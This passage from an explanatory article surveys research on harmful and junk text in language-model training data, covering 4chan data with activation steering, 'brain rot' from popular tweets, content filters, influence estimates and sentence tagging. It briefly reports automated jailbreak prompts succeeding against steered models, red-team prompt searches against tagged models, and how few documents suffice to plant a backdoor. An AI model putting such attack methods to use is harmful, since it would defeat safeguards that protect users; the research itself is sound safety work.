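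Olmo-1B provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Probes of its attention heads classified statements about minority groups as toxic or harmless about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained without it. The model trained with 4chan data also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, and these are the heads that matter for the next step.

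### Steering away from abuse

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes. In simplified form, software replaces h with

h − αv

where v is the direction for toxicity and α is the strength. Any concept that overlaps with v moves as well. If α is 10 and the overlap with anatomy is 0.8, the activations shift by eight units along the direction for anatomy. With an overlap of 0.2, they shift by only two. A less entangled direction therefore lets researchers suppress abuse with less damage to everything else.

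Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads at three strengths and tested the models on two sets of prompts. ToxiGen contains harmful and harmless statements about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains openings that tend to draw abusive continuations. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, a rough measure of how much steering reduced the models' ability. Lower scores and losses are better.

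| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

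On ToxiGen, weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, and it raised loss much less. The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 4chan model with medium steering was about as toxic as the clean model with strong steering, and their losses were nearly equal. The most thorough detoxification also made the model much worse at predicting text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23 and its perplexity from about 14 to 25.

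Steering worked best on the model with 10% 4chan data. Above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean one. The pattern was similar for DPO, a common post-training method that teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen, compared with 27.5 for the model with 10% 4chan data and 26.9 for the one with 15%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample answers, made a difference of less than two points.

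The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, 46% of 200 attacks succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 attacks that could easily be due to chance.

A large developer can't assume that 10% is the right share for its own models. Li and colleagues say that the best share needs to be found by experiment and that their models and datasets were small. A tenth of their corpus is about 2 billion tokens of 4chan, while 4chan's share of C4 was at least 100,000 times smaller than a tenth. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which also used small models, notes that nobody yet knows how safety measures taken during pretraining scale up.

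The choice of tests is another weakness. The researchers used ToxiGen both to train probes and to evaluate the steered models, which may be one reason the gains were larger on that test. Perspective's scores also reflect the tone of a text, so the results don't show whether a steered model still reproduces the false beliefs common on 4chan.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) offers partial support at a larger scale. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as much text. With ordinary sampling, the base models trained only on safe text were the most likely to continue harmful prompts. Models trained on harmful material earlier also had more distinct internal representations of safe and harmful text. However, the researchers had rewritten the harmful material with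 warnings, turned it into examples of refusing a request or marked it with a special tag, rather than using it raw. The refusals alone might explain why the models were safer.

### Short, popular and sensational posts

Much of social media is shallow without being abusive. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether such posts damage models that have already completed their training. They used a million public posts from Twitter, now X, and defined junk in two ways:

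- By engagement, junk was a post of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- By content, junk was a post that GPT-4o-mini classified as sensational, misleading, superficial or spam-like. The control posts were ones it rated as thoughtful or informative. Its labels agreed with human judgments 76% of the time.

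The researchers trained four finished assistants further on 1.22 million tokens of junk posts, control posts or a mixture, going through the text three times. They then gave each model a short round of instruction tuning. The table shows how Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four, scored on science questions it had to reason through step by step and on finding information in long texts.

| Share of junk | Reasoning (engagement) | Long texts (engagement) | Reasoning (content) | Long texts (content) |
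|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Before any of this training, the model scored 77.2 on reasoning and 93.9 on long texts.

Training on junk alone clearly harmed the models, especially when the researchers chose the posts by engagement. With 20% junk, however, scores were within about a point of the control. Even an 80% share of sensational posts made almost no difference. The other models lost less reasoning ability than Llama. Qwen 2.5 7B's score, for example, fell from 88.0 with control posts to 83.5 with popular junk.

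Most of Llama's mistakes on the science questions came from answering without working through the problem. Short posts may teach a model to write short answers, but length can't be the only cause. A model trained on short posts of any popularity got 65.7% of the questions right, while one trained on posts that were both short and popular got 57.3%. Since the training text doesn't include the number of likes, popular posts must differ in their wording. For instance, they were more negative and more often in the first person.

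The finding about "dark" personality traits is less consistent across models. Llama's psychopathy score on a questionnaire rose from 39.7 after training on control posts to 75.7 after training on popular junk, while Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 0.3 to 1.1.

About half of the 20-point drop in reasoning after training on popular junk tweets also occurred when Xing and colleagues trained Llama on ordinary pages from C4, a filtered web corpus. Its reasoning score fell from 77.2 to 66.6 with C4 and to 66.8 with randomly chosen tweets. For long texts, the junk does seem to lower the score, since the model scored 90.3 after C4, 76.4 after random tweets and 71.0 after popular junk.

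### How far later training repaired the damage

The researchers tried to undo the harm with more instruction tuning, using up to 50,000 examples, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. In the best repaired models, the gap from the original model shrank only from 20.0 to 17.3 points on reasoning, but from 22.9 to 9 points on long texts. Extra training on C4 or on the control tweets helped less.

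Xing and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the damage is deeply rooted, because the repair used only about 6 million tokens of general-purpose examples, far fewer than developers use to build an assistant. Feedback from a stronger model also brought the rate of skipped reasoning back close to normal without retraining, which suggests that part of the problem was a tendency to answer briefly.

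The effect also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. After training on only junk posts, the model scored 71.0 on long texts at the original rate and 87.6 at a rate ten times lower. At a rate ten times higher, even training on control posts reduced the score to 40.3.

Like the GPT-4chan results, these provide little evidence about the effect of a trace of junk in a large corpus. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 1.22 million tokens of junk would be one in 12 million. The researchers say they did not set out to simulate pretraining from scratch. Their results are more relevant to a developer who updates a finished model with a feed of recent posts.

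### Larger tests from 2026

Xing and colleagues later also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its score on the harder science questions fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on pure popular junk. They report no control group for this model, so some of the fall may come from the extra training itself.

*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reuses the idea to test a method for choosing training data. The method was given a mix of 45,000 junk samples and 5,000 good ones, and 87.6% of the samples it picked were good. A model trained on them predicted good text better than one trained on a competing method's selection. These results help evaluate the method but don't replicate the original finding.

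*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) is the most informative larger test of junk in pretraining. The researchers trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of raw Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. They then measured how well the models predicted text from C4, educational web pages and synthetic textbooks. Small models did better with filtered text. But on a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters did best with no filter if they trained for long enough.

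The group then added worse junk, including strings of random letters and real web pages with their words shuffled. Both made the smallest model worse. But a model with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled pages than without them, even when there were several times as many shuffled pages as normal ones. A shuffled page still shows which words tend to occur together, so a model can learn from it.

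Mohri and colleagues explain the role of size with a simplified model. Suppose the training data contains ρ patterns from different kinds of text, and the inputs are distinct enough to tell the kinds apart. Rank the patterns by strength, from σ₁ down to σ_ρ. A model with room for only r of them has an extra error of

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²_ρ

A small model has to drop the weaker patterns, so patterns from junk can displace useful ones. Once r reaches ρ, the extra error is zero and the junk takes up only time and space. The argument for adding 4chan data is similar, because in both cases a model can handle bad text if it can identify what kind of text it is.

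Filtering is still worthwhile for now, because at current scales a bad page takes the place of a better one in training. The strictest filter left only 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, so training repeated them many times. Developers with trillions of filtered tokens are not yet so short of good text. The researchers estimate that training on the whole pool behind DCLM-Baseline would start to beat training on text from one standard filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.

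Their result also doesn't extend to false claims in fluent text. They expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it often reads that claim in training. In a small check of crawled pages related to exam questions, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least 12 to one. The check did not cover subjects like vaccines, where errors are more common.

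### Abusive text compared with shallow text

These experiments differ in what they fed the models and in what they tested afterwards.

| Study | Text | Highest dose | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | pages with high toxicity or low quality scores | as found in C4 and The Pile | base models, some fine-tuned for a test |
| Li and colleagues | abusive posts | 25% of pretraining | base models, before and after detoxification |
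| Xing and colleagues | shallow posts | 100% of a short later stage | assistants, tuned again afterwards |
| Mohri and colleagues | raw web pages and meaningless text | about 90% of pretraining | base models |

Abusive text made base models more abusive, so a developer who plans to release a base model without further training has a good reason to remove it. The case for removing it is weaker for an assistant, because the small models that Li and colleagues pretrained on some abusive text were less abusive after DPO than those pretrained without it. Neither Li and colleagues nor Longpre and colleagues found that abusive text reduced general ability.

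Shallow posts reduced the model's ability, but only in large amounts at the end of training, and their toxicity seems to have contributed little. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the popular junk averaged 0.052 and its control 0.031. The sensational junk differed more from its control, at 0.054 against 0.017, but did less damage. A filter that removed the most toxic tweets would have left most of the ones that harmed the model.

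## Filters meant to separate harmful text from unpleasant text

Text is unpleasant if it offends or repels readers and harmful if training on it measurably worsens what a model does, and it can be one without the other. The popular tweets that damaged Llama's reasoning were mild, while the 4chan posts that Li and colleagues added to a clean corpus were vile but barely changed general ability. Nearly all filters judge the text itself, though some look at single words and others at tone, purpose, subject, source or factual claims.

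### Word blocklists

A word blocklist removes every page that contains a listed word, whatever the context. For C4, Google used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examined a random 100,000 of the pages this list removed, sorted into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. In a small sample of removed pages that researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

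The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest. This is probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a page of 430 words has a 4% chance of removal and a page of 1,400 words has a 13% chance. The filter therefore removes a larger share of long articles, which are often more informative.

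The blocklist used to build C4 also removes text from some groups of writers more often than others. Researchers used software to estimate which variety of English each page most resembled, and found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were in African American English. The researchers recommend against using blocklists to build a corpus.

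*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the C4 list again, along with a list of slurs and two toxicity classifiers, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That isn't a general error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The students also often disagreed with each other.

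The same audit shows what these filters miss. All four passed an advertisement for cannabis gummies.

### Toxicity scores

A toxicity classifier reads a whole passage and estimates how likely people are to find it abusive. It can recognize an insult made of ordinary words and learn that a word is harmless in some contexts. But it is trained on human ratings, so it also learns any pattern in them. One classifier in the 2026 audit flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine the blood clots inside.

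*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports a more serious error, in which detoxified models became worse at understanding and continuing text in African American English. It traces this to the ratings in the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers, where that dialect and mentions of minority groups often appeared in examples labelled toxic. The researchers fine-tuned finished models or steered their output, so this is only indirect evidence about filtering a corpus. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) examines filtering the training data as well as other methods, and reports that reducing toxicity also worsened coverage of marginalized groups and their dialects.

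Another weakness of Perspective, which Longpre and colleagues used to filter C4, is that it was trained on online comments, which are much shorter than most web pages. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 491 pages by splitting each page into blocks of 500 characters and using the highest score. With this method, a single quoted insult can cause a long news report to be flagged.

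Perspective caught 51% of the pages that two experts had labelled toxic, and 80% of the pages it flagged were toxic. It missed so many partly because the experts' definition of toxic included health disinformation, fraud and encouragement of self-harm, none of which has to sound rude.

### Promoting a harm or discussing it

Mendu's group judged pages by their purpose. A page on preventing suicide shares much of its vocabulary with a page that encourages it, but only the second is dangerous to a reader. They labelled each page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five harms: hate and violence, sexual content, illegal activities, self-inflicted harm, and "ideological harm", which includes health disinformation, conspiracy theories and political radicalization. Topical pages discuss a harm neutrally or try to prevent it, while toxic pages promote it.

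GPT-4o labeled 3 million web pages using a detailed prompt. HarmFormer, a much smaller model with 149 million parameters, was then trained to reproduce those labels. It reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page. The table shows how well it identified toxic pages.

| Harm | Share of flagged pages that were toxic | Share of toxic pages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92% | 88% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 88% | 88% |
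| Illegal activities | 77% | 75% |
| Ideological harm | 64% | 57% |
| Hate and violence | 59% | 44% |
| Any harm | 88% | 81% |

HarmFormer is good at detecting pornography but much worse at detecting misinformation. Most of its false alarms were pages that reported a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. GPT-4o often misclassified these pages too.

The table overstates HarmFormer's performance because it treats GPT-4o's labels as the correct answers. GPT-4o caught only 57% of the pages that experts labeled as ideologically harmful. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, HarmFormer would catch about 57% of the pages GPT-4o caught, or roughly a third of all ideologically harmful pages.

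GPT-4o labeled 0.2% of Common Crawl pages as promoting an ideological harm, compared with 0.5% in C4 and 0.6% in FineWeb. Ordinary filtering had therefore more than doubled the share, probably because it removed shops and pornography and kept articles. It also raised the share of topical pages on these subjects from 0.7% to 1.6% in C4 and 2.1% in FineWeb. All three collections had at least three topical pages for every toxic one, so a filter that couldn't tell them apart would remove mostly journalism and research.

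Mendu and colleagues labeled pages by what they seemed to be for. They did not train a language model with and without the toxic pages, and it is still unknown which of the labeled pages make a model worse.

### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Researchers have trained such models for another type of filter, which looks for a subject instead of an attitude. The text it removes may be accurate, courteous and useful to scientists. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

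1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms picks out every document that contains at least two of them. This was 8.42% of the main pretraining data.
2. A classifier reads those documents and removes any that it gives at least about a 1% chance of being relevant to biological threats.

The blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant, even though more than a third of the test set was. That proportion would presumably be lower on the open web, where relevant documents are much rarer. The blocklist includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which could easily appear on a page for medical students. The classifier is meant to keep such pages from being filtered out.

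The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using different versions of the filter. They removed test questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Guessing would score about 25% on both biology tests.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, without seeing the options | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
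| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Without the answer options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their general scores hardly fell, although accuracy on MMLU dropped by one to two points. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The models regained little of the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on relevant papers. However, they could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so the filter offers less protection if a chatbot can search the web.

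Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built six classifiers and compared them on test documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harm, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

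They then trained pairs of language models that were identical except for the filter. The small classifier alone lowered accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Other abilities did not decline significantly. But when Sonnet checked what the small classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic test documents, and that a written definition may not capture harm as well as labelled examples do. Accuracy on the test documents was therefore a poor predictor of which filter would work.

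A filter can also remove only part of a page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. For example, a page about hydroponic farming could lose a phrase on foodborne illness and keep the rest. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than removing documents did. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens set back medical learning as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would have, compared with a 30-fold cut for removing whole documents.

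Removing a subject from the training data doesn't prevent a model from making false claims about it. The filtered models failed to detect that they lacked medical knowledge, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A developer worried about vaccine myths wants a model that can give the accurate account, so the good medical text has to stay.

O'Brien's group suspects that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a small set of documents contains it, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on particular facts. Antivaccine claims fall somewhere between these, because they are specific but appear on many pages, including pages that refute them. A filter thorough enough to keep a model from learning that people link vaccines to autism would also remove the rebuttals.

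Filtering mistakes do more harm if a developer uses the flagged text instead of just discarding it. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model against text that a filter has flagged. If the filter flags a useful page by mistake, the training data loses that page, and the model may also learn to predict similar text less well.

It is difficult to tell how widely large companies use such filters. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that these companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, although OpenAI has said that it removed hazardous biosecurity text from the data for an open-weights model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing adult content and unnecessary personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

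### Ratings of sites and checks on claims

The filter that takes the least computation checks only a page's address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how developers checked addresses against a list of 4.6 million domains and scored the words in each address before processing any text. Many corpora use the UT1 lists, which schools also use to control internet access. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports that the adult list has about 3.7 million entries and that its maintainer updates it two or three times a week.

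Some developers decide which sites to block by sampling their pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that blocked any site on which more than a small fraction of pages contained the name of a dating site or certain banned expressions. The filter also blocked 5ch.net, a large anonymous forum. The paper acknowledges that its low limits, chosen to catch more harmful sites, also blocked many harmless ones.

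These lists mostly cover pornography, gambling and similar content, but a developer could use ratings of a site's accuracy in the same way. Such ratings would catch a polite essay on a known antivaccine site, which a filter based on tone would miss, but not copies of it on new sites or on general platforms such as Substack.

A check on the claims themselves is the only one of these methods that addresses truth directly. Software has to find the factual claims on a page, work out whether the writer asserts or rejects them, find reliable evidence and compare the two. The knowledge graph that Alber's team used for medical answers covers part of this work. Small errors add up over a page. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims and a page makes 20 of them, the chance that it rejects at least one is

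1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

so a developer who deleted every page with a rejected claim would lose nearly a fifth of the accurate ones.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a small safety classifier scored 1.15 trillion tokens in 579 GPU-hours. A language model with 35 billion parameters took about 13,000 GPU-hours to write a short comment on each of 51.4 million documents. At that rate, a billion documents would take about 253,000 GPU-hours, or about $500,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Kimi K2.5, a larger model that the researchers rejected as too expensive, would have needed about 17 million GPU-hours, or more than $30 million. Neither estimate includes the cost of searching for evidence.

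A developer could spend less by checking only pages on subjects where errors are dangerous. If 2% of a billion pages were about health, the 35-billion-parameter model could check them all for about $10,000. Accuracy is a harder problem than cost, judging by how the models that Zhang and colleagues tested performed on Poison Fountain's errors.

### Four pages through the filters

Consider four pages that a crawler might collect:

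- a forum post with the correct measles vaccination schedule and a string of obscene names for parents who delay it;
- the retired nurse's polite essay on how vaccines cause autism;
- a hospital's page that quotes the nurse's main claim and explains why it is wrong;
- a fluent, machine-written article on travel vaccines that cites a trial nobody ever ran.

Nobody has run these pages through the filters, but the table gives the likely results.

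| Filter | Abusive post | Nurse's essay | Hospital page | Invented trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word blocklist | removes it | keeps it | usually keeps it | keeps it |
| Toxicity score | removes it | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
| HarmFormer | may remove it | misses it more often than not | may remove it by mistake | probably keeps it |
| Biothreat filter | keeps it | usually keeps it | may flag it, then keep it | usually keeps it |
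| Site ratings | depends on the forum | removes it only from a listed site | keeps it | keeps it if the site is new |
| Claim check | keeps it | removes it | keeps it if the software recognizes the quotation | removes it only after a search for the trial |

The filters that take little compute most reliably remove the one page that is medically accurate but rude. A developer may still want to drop it for its tone, but removing it won't improve a model's answers about measles.

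The hospital page is the hardest to handle automatically. It contains the same false sentence as the nurse's essay, and the rebuttal may come several paragraphs later. A filter that reads only the beginning of a page, or scores it in small blocks, can miss it. Rathi and Radford's method could remove just the quoted claim, but the explanation that follows would make less sense.

The article with the invented trial passes nearly every filter. An AI-text detector might flag it, but not because of the error. A claim check has to establish that the trial does not exist, which takes a wider search than confirming that a real one does.

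### When harmful text is rare

As with AI-text detectors, false alarms pile up when the target is rare. Suppose that 1% of a billion documents are harmful, and that a filter has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%:

- there are 10 million harmful documents, and the filter removes 9.5 million of them;
- there are 990 million harmless documents, and the filter removes 5% of them, or 49.5 million.

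The harmful share of what it removes is

9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) = 16%

so five of every six deleted documents were harmless. If only 0.1% of the documents were harmful, the figure would be below 2%.

The classifier used in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gave 1.0% of documents the most severe of six ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 re-rated 975 of these, giving 2.7% the same rating and labeling 61% benign. Typical false positives were domain-registration records, safety data sheets and source code. The classifier came from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), where the main goal was to avoid missing unsafe text. The audit covered only documents the classifier had flagged, so it doesn't show how many unsafe documents the classifier missed.

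A filter can still be useful when only about 16% of the documents it removes are harmful. In the worked example, the filter reduces the harmful share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.05% and removes 5% of the good documents. Developers already discard about 98% of a crawl, so losing another 5% at random would hardly matter. But the losses are rarely random. If most of the 49.5 million harmless documents removed are medical pages or are written in one dialect, a model may learn much less about medicine or that dialect. A developer therefore needs to know which harmless documents a filter removes as well as how many.

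A second filter helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of those of the first. If an equally accurate second filter checks the 59 million flagged documents, deleting only those it also rejects removes 9.0 million harmful documents and 2.5 million harmless ones, so 78% of the deletions are correct. This is the reasoning behind O'Brien's two stages. In practice, two filters often misclassify the same pages, such as news reports about hate crimes, so the gain is smaller.

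The single filter also leaves 500,000 harmful documents in the corpus. That number is probably tolerable if the documents contain scattered insults, but it is 2,000 times the number Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor.

### Judging text by its effect on a model

The most direct way to find harmful text is to train one model with the suspect text and another without it, then compare them. This measures h(b) − h(w), a document's extra damage, provided that ordinary pages replace the removed text. Chen's group kept the number of documents equal for this reason, and O'Brien's group repeated some data to match the number of tokens.

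O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite thousands of biology papers with false information, expecting that further training on them would make the filtered models even less capable. They found no convincing evidence that it did, and the training often raised the models' biology scores. They suspect that the models still learned enough biological vocabulary from the papers to guess well on the tests, and that the errors didn't form a consistent set of false beliefs.

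Such comparisons are too expensive to run for individual documents. One training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours, and a $476,000 contract covered the whole series of pretraining runs. A developer can test a few large groups, such as all pages from one forum or all pages that a classifier rates as toxic, and repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance. Documents also overlap in content, so if 1,000 pages make the same false claim, removing all of them might change the model's answer even though removing any one would have almost no effect.

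Influence estimates try to predict the effect of a single document without another training run. Start with a test question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, and the model's loss on the correct answer. The gradient of that loss is a list of numbers showing how it would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. Call this list g_test, and let g_doc be the gradient for the document. One small training step on the document, with learning rate η, changes the loss on the correct answer by about

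−η (g_test · g_doc)

If a model has only two parameters, and g_test is (1, −3) and g_doc is (2, 1), their dot product is 1 × 2 + (−3) × 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on the document raises the loss on the correct answer by 0.01, which makes that answer slightly less likely. A complete influence function also estimates how the rest of training would respond. This requires a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it for large models.

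In principle, this method could separate the nurse's essay from the hospital page. Both contain the false claim, but training on the hospital page should make the correct answer more likely. The method could also find influential text that filtering by subject would miss. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English pages, and warn that a document can improve an ability without containing knowledge obviously related to it. They cite earlier evidence that influence varies widely between the tokens of a single document.

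There is still little evidence that influence estimates make good filters for pretraining. Chen and colleagues mention them only as a direction for future work. In *SafeLens* (2026), influence-guided filtering raised the accuracy of an unsafe-video detector from 73.9% to 76.7%, but the filter cleaned a labelled training set in which many labels were wrong. A web corpus is far larger and has no such labels.

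The measured effect also depends on the tests. The article with the invented trial, like a planted trigger, would look harmless until a tester happened to ask about that trial. Screening the text doesn't guarantee safety either, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model behave worse.

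## Labelling, rewriting and rebalancing instead of deleting

Deleting a document also removes anything useful a model could have learned from it, including what bad text looks like. Instead, developers can label bad text, rewrite it, or leave it in and add good text to outweigh it.

### Why keep bad text

Longpre's group found that strict toxicity filtering made models worse at spotting abuse, which suggests that a model trained on few insults may fail to recognize one. Filtering out false claims may have a similar effect. Someone who pastes in a WhatsApp message about vaccines and asks whether it is true needs a model that can recognize the common myths, but nobody seems to have tested whether removing antivaccine text from a corpus weakens that ability.

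Deletion can also make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, researchers gave models with 1.7 billion parameters the same safety training and then fine-tuned them on school math problems, since even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken safety training. Afterwards, a model pretrained on unedited text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. The researchers think the second model had seen too little unsafe text to learn how to respond to it.

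The follow-up by Sam and colleagues suggests that deleting unsafe text can also reduce a model's knowledge. A model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for a model that also saw rewritten versions of the unsafe text from the start. However, the two models' average scores on seven benchmarks were only about one point apart, so the trivia result may exaggerate the loss.

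### Tags for good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a labelling method called conditional training. Earlier researchers had put tags before whole documents, but Korbak's team found that tagging smaller pieces of text worked much better. For toxicity, their version has four steps:

1. A classifier scores every sentence in the corpus for toxicity.
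2. Software puts a "good" tag before each sentence with an acceptable score and a "bad" tag before the others.
3. The model trains on the tags and the sentences together.
4. When someone uses the model, the software starts its output with the "good" tag.

An ordinary model learns a mixture of the two kinds of text:

P(text) = P(good) × P(text | good) + P(bad) × P(text | bad)

The tags let a model learn the two parts separately, and the "good" tag selects the first. This resembles the persona theory, except that the model no longer has to infer the kind of speaker from the style.

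Suppose 5% of sentences are abusive, and 40% of those contain a slur, compared with 0.1% of the rest. An ordinary model would write a slur in about 2.1% of its sentences. If the classifier catches four-fifths of the abusive sentences and flags no others, the tagged model would do so in about 0.5%. Deleting the sentences tagged as bad would give the same 0.5%, because either way the model learns to imitate the abuse the classifier missed. But tagging also lets the model learn from the sentences that deletion would have removed.

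Korbak's team tested this on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens from The Pile. Tagging reduced the average toxicity of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering was also effective, but it reduced general ability more than any other method in two other tests, on avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code. Tagging from the start of training worked better than introducing tags only for the last half or tenth.

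The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so part of the improvement may reflect the classifier's quirks. The tagged models were also vulnerable to attack. When another model searched for prompts that would make them produce abuse, its prompts were still getting more effective after ten rounds.

### Tags for the source

Labelling a page with its address takes less work because the crawler has already recorded it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without one. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to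 reach the same score. Gao's team ran each experiment only once, but found gains at four model sizes and with three corpora.

Users can also put a web address before a question. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with 4chan's and 60.9% with a trivia website's. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the model's writing less toxic. Even invented addresses could help if they suggested the right kind of site.

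Source labels seem well suited to antivaccine forums, because nobody has to judge whether each post is true. A model could learn that certain claims are common on certain sites and rare elsewhere. Like site ratings, source labels would do little about text on general platforms or new sites. Their benefit for vaccine questions is untested.

Training with labels can make a model worse at working out the context from a short prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this using artificial languages whose structure the researchers knew exactly. With longer prompts, the models caught up with those trained without labels. The labels had probably given them less practice at inferring the context from the text itself. If this carries over to real language, it matters for chatbots, since many health questions are a single sentence.

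### Labels written by a language model

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested labels at a larger scale. A language model graded documents on style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. The researchers then put either an overall label, from "low" to "high", or a short written critique before each document. When they trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, labelling only the math and code documents raised its average benchmark score from 43.1 to 48.7. When they continued training an existing model on math and code, labelling matched ordinary training with as little as 1/2.8 of the computation, even counting the computation used for grading. The gain depended on using a label in the prompt to ask for good text. Without one, the model did about as well as a model trained on unlabelled documents.

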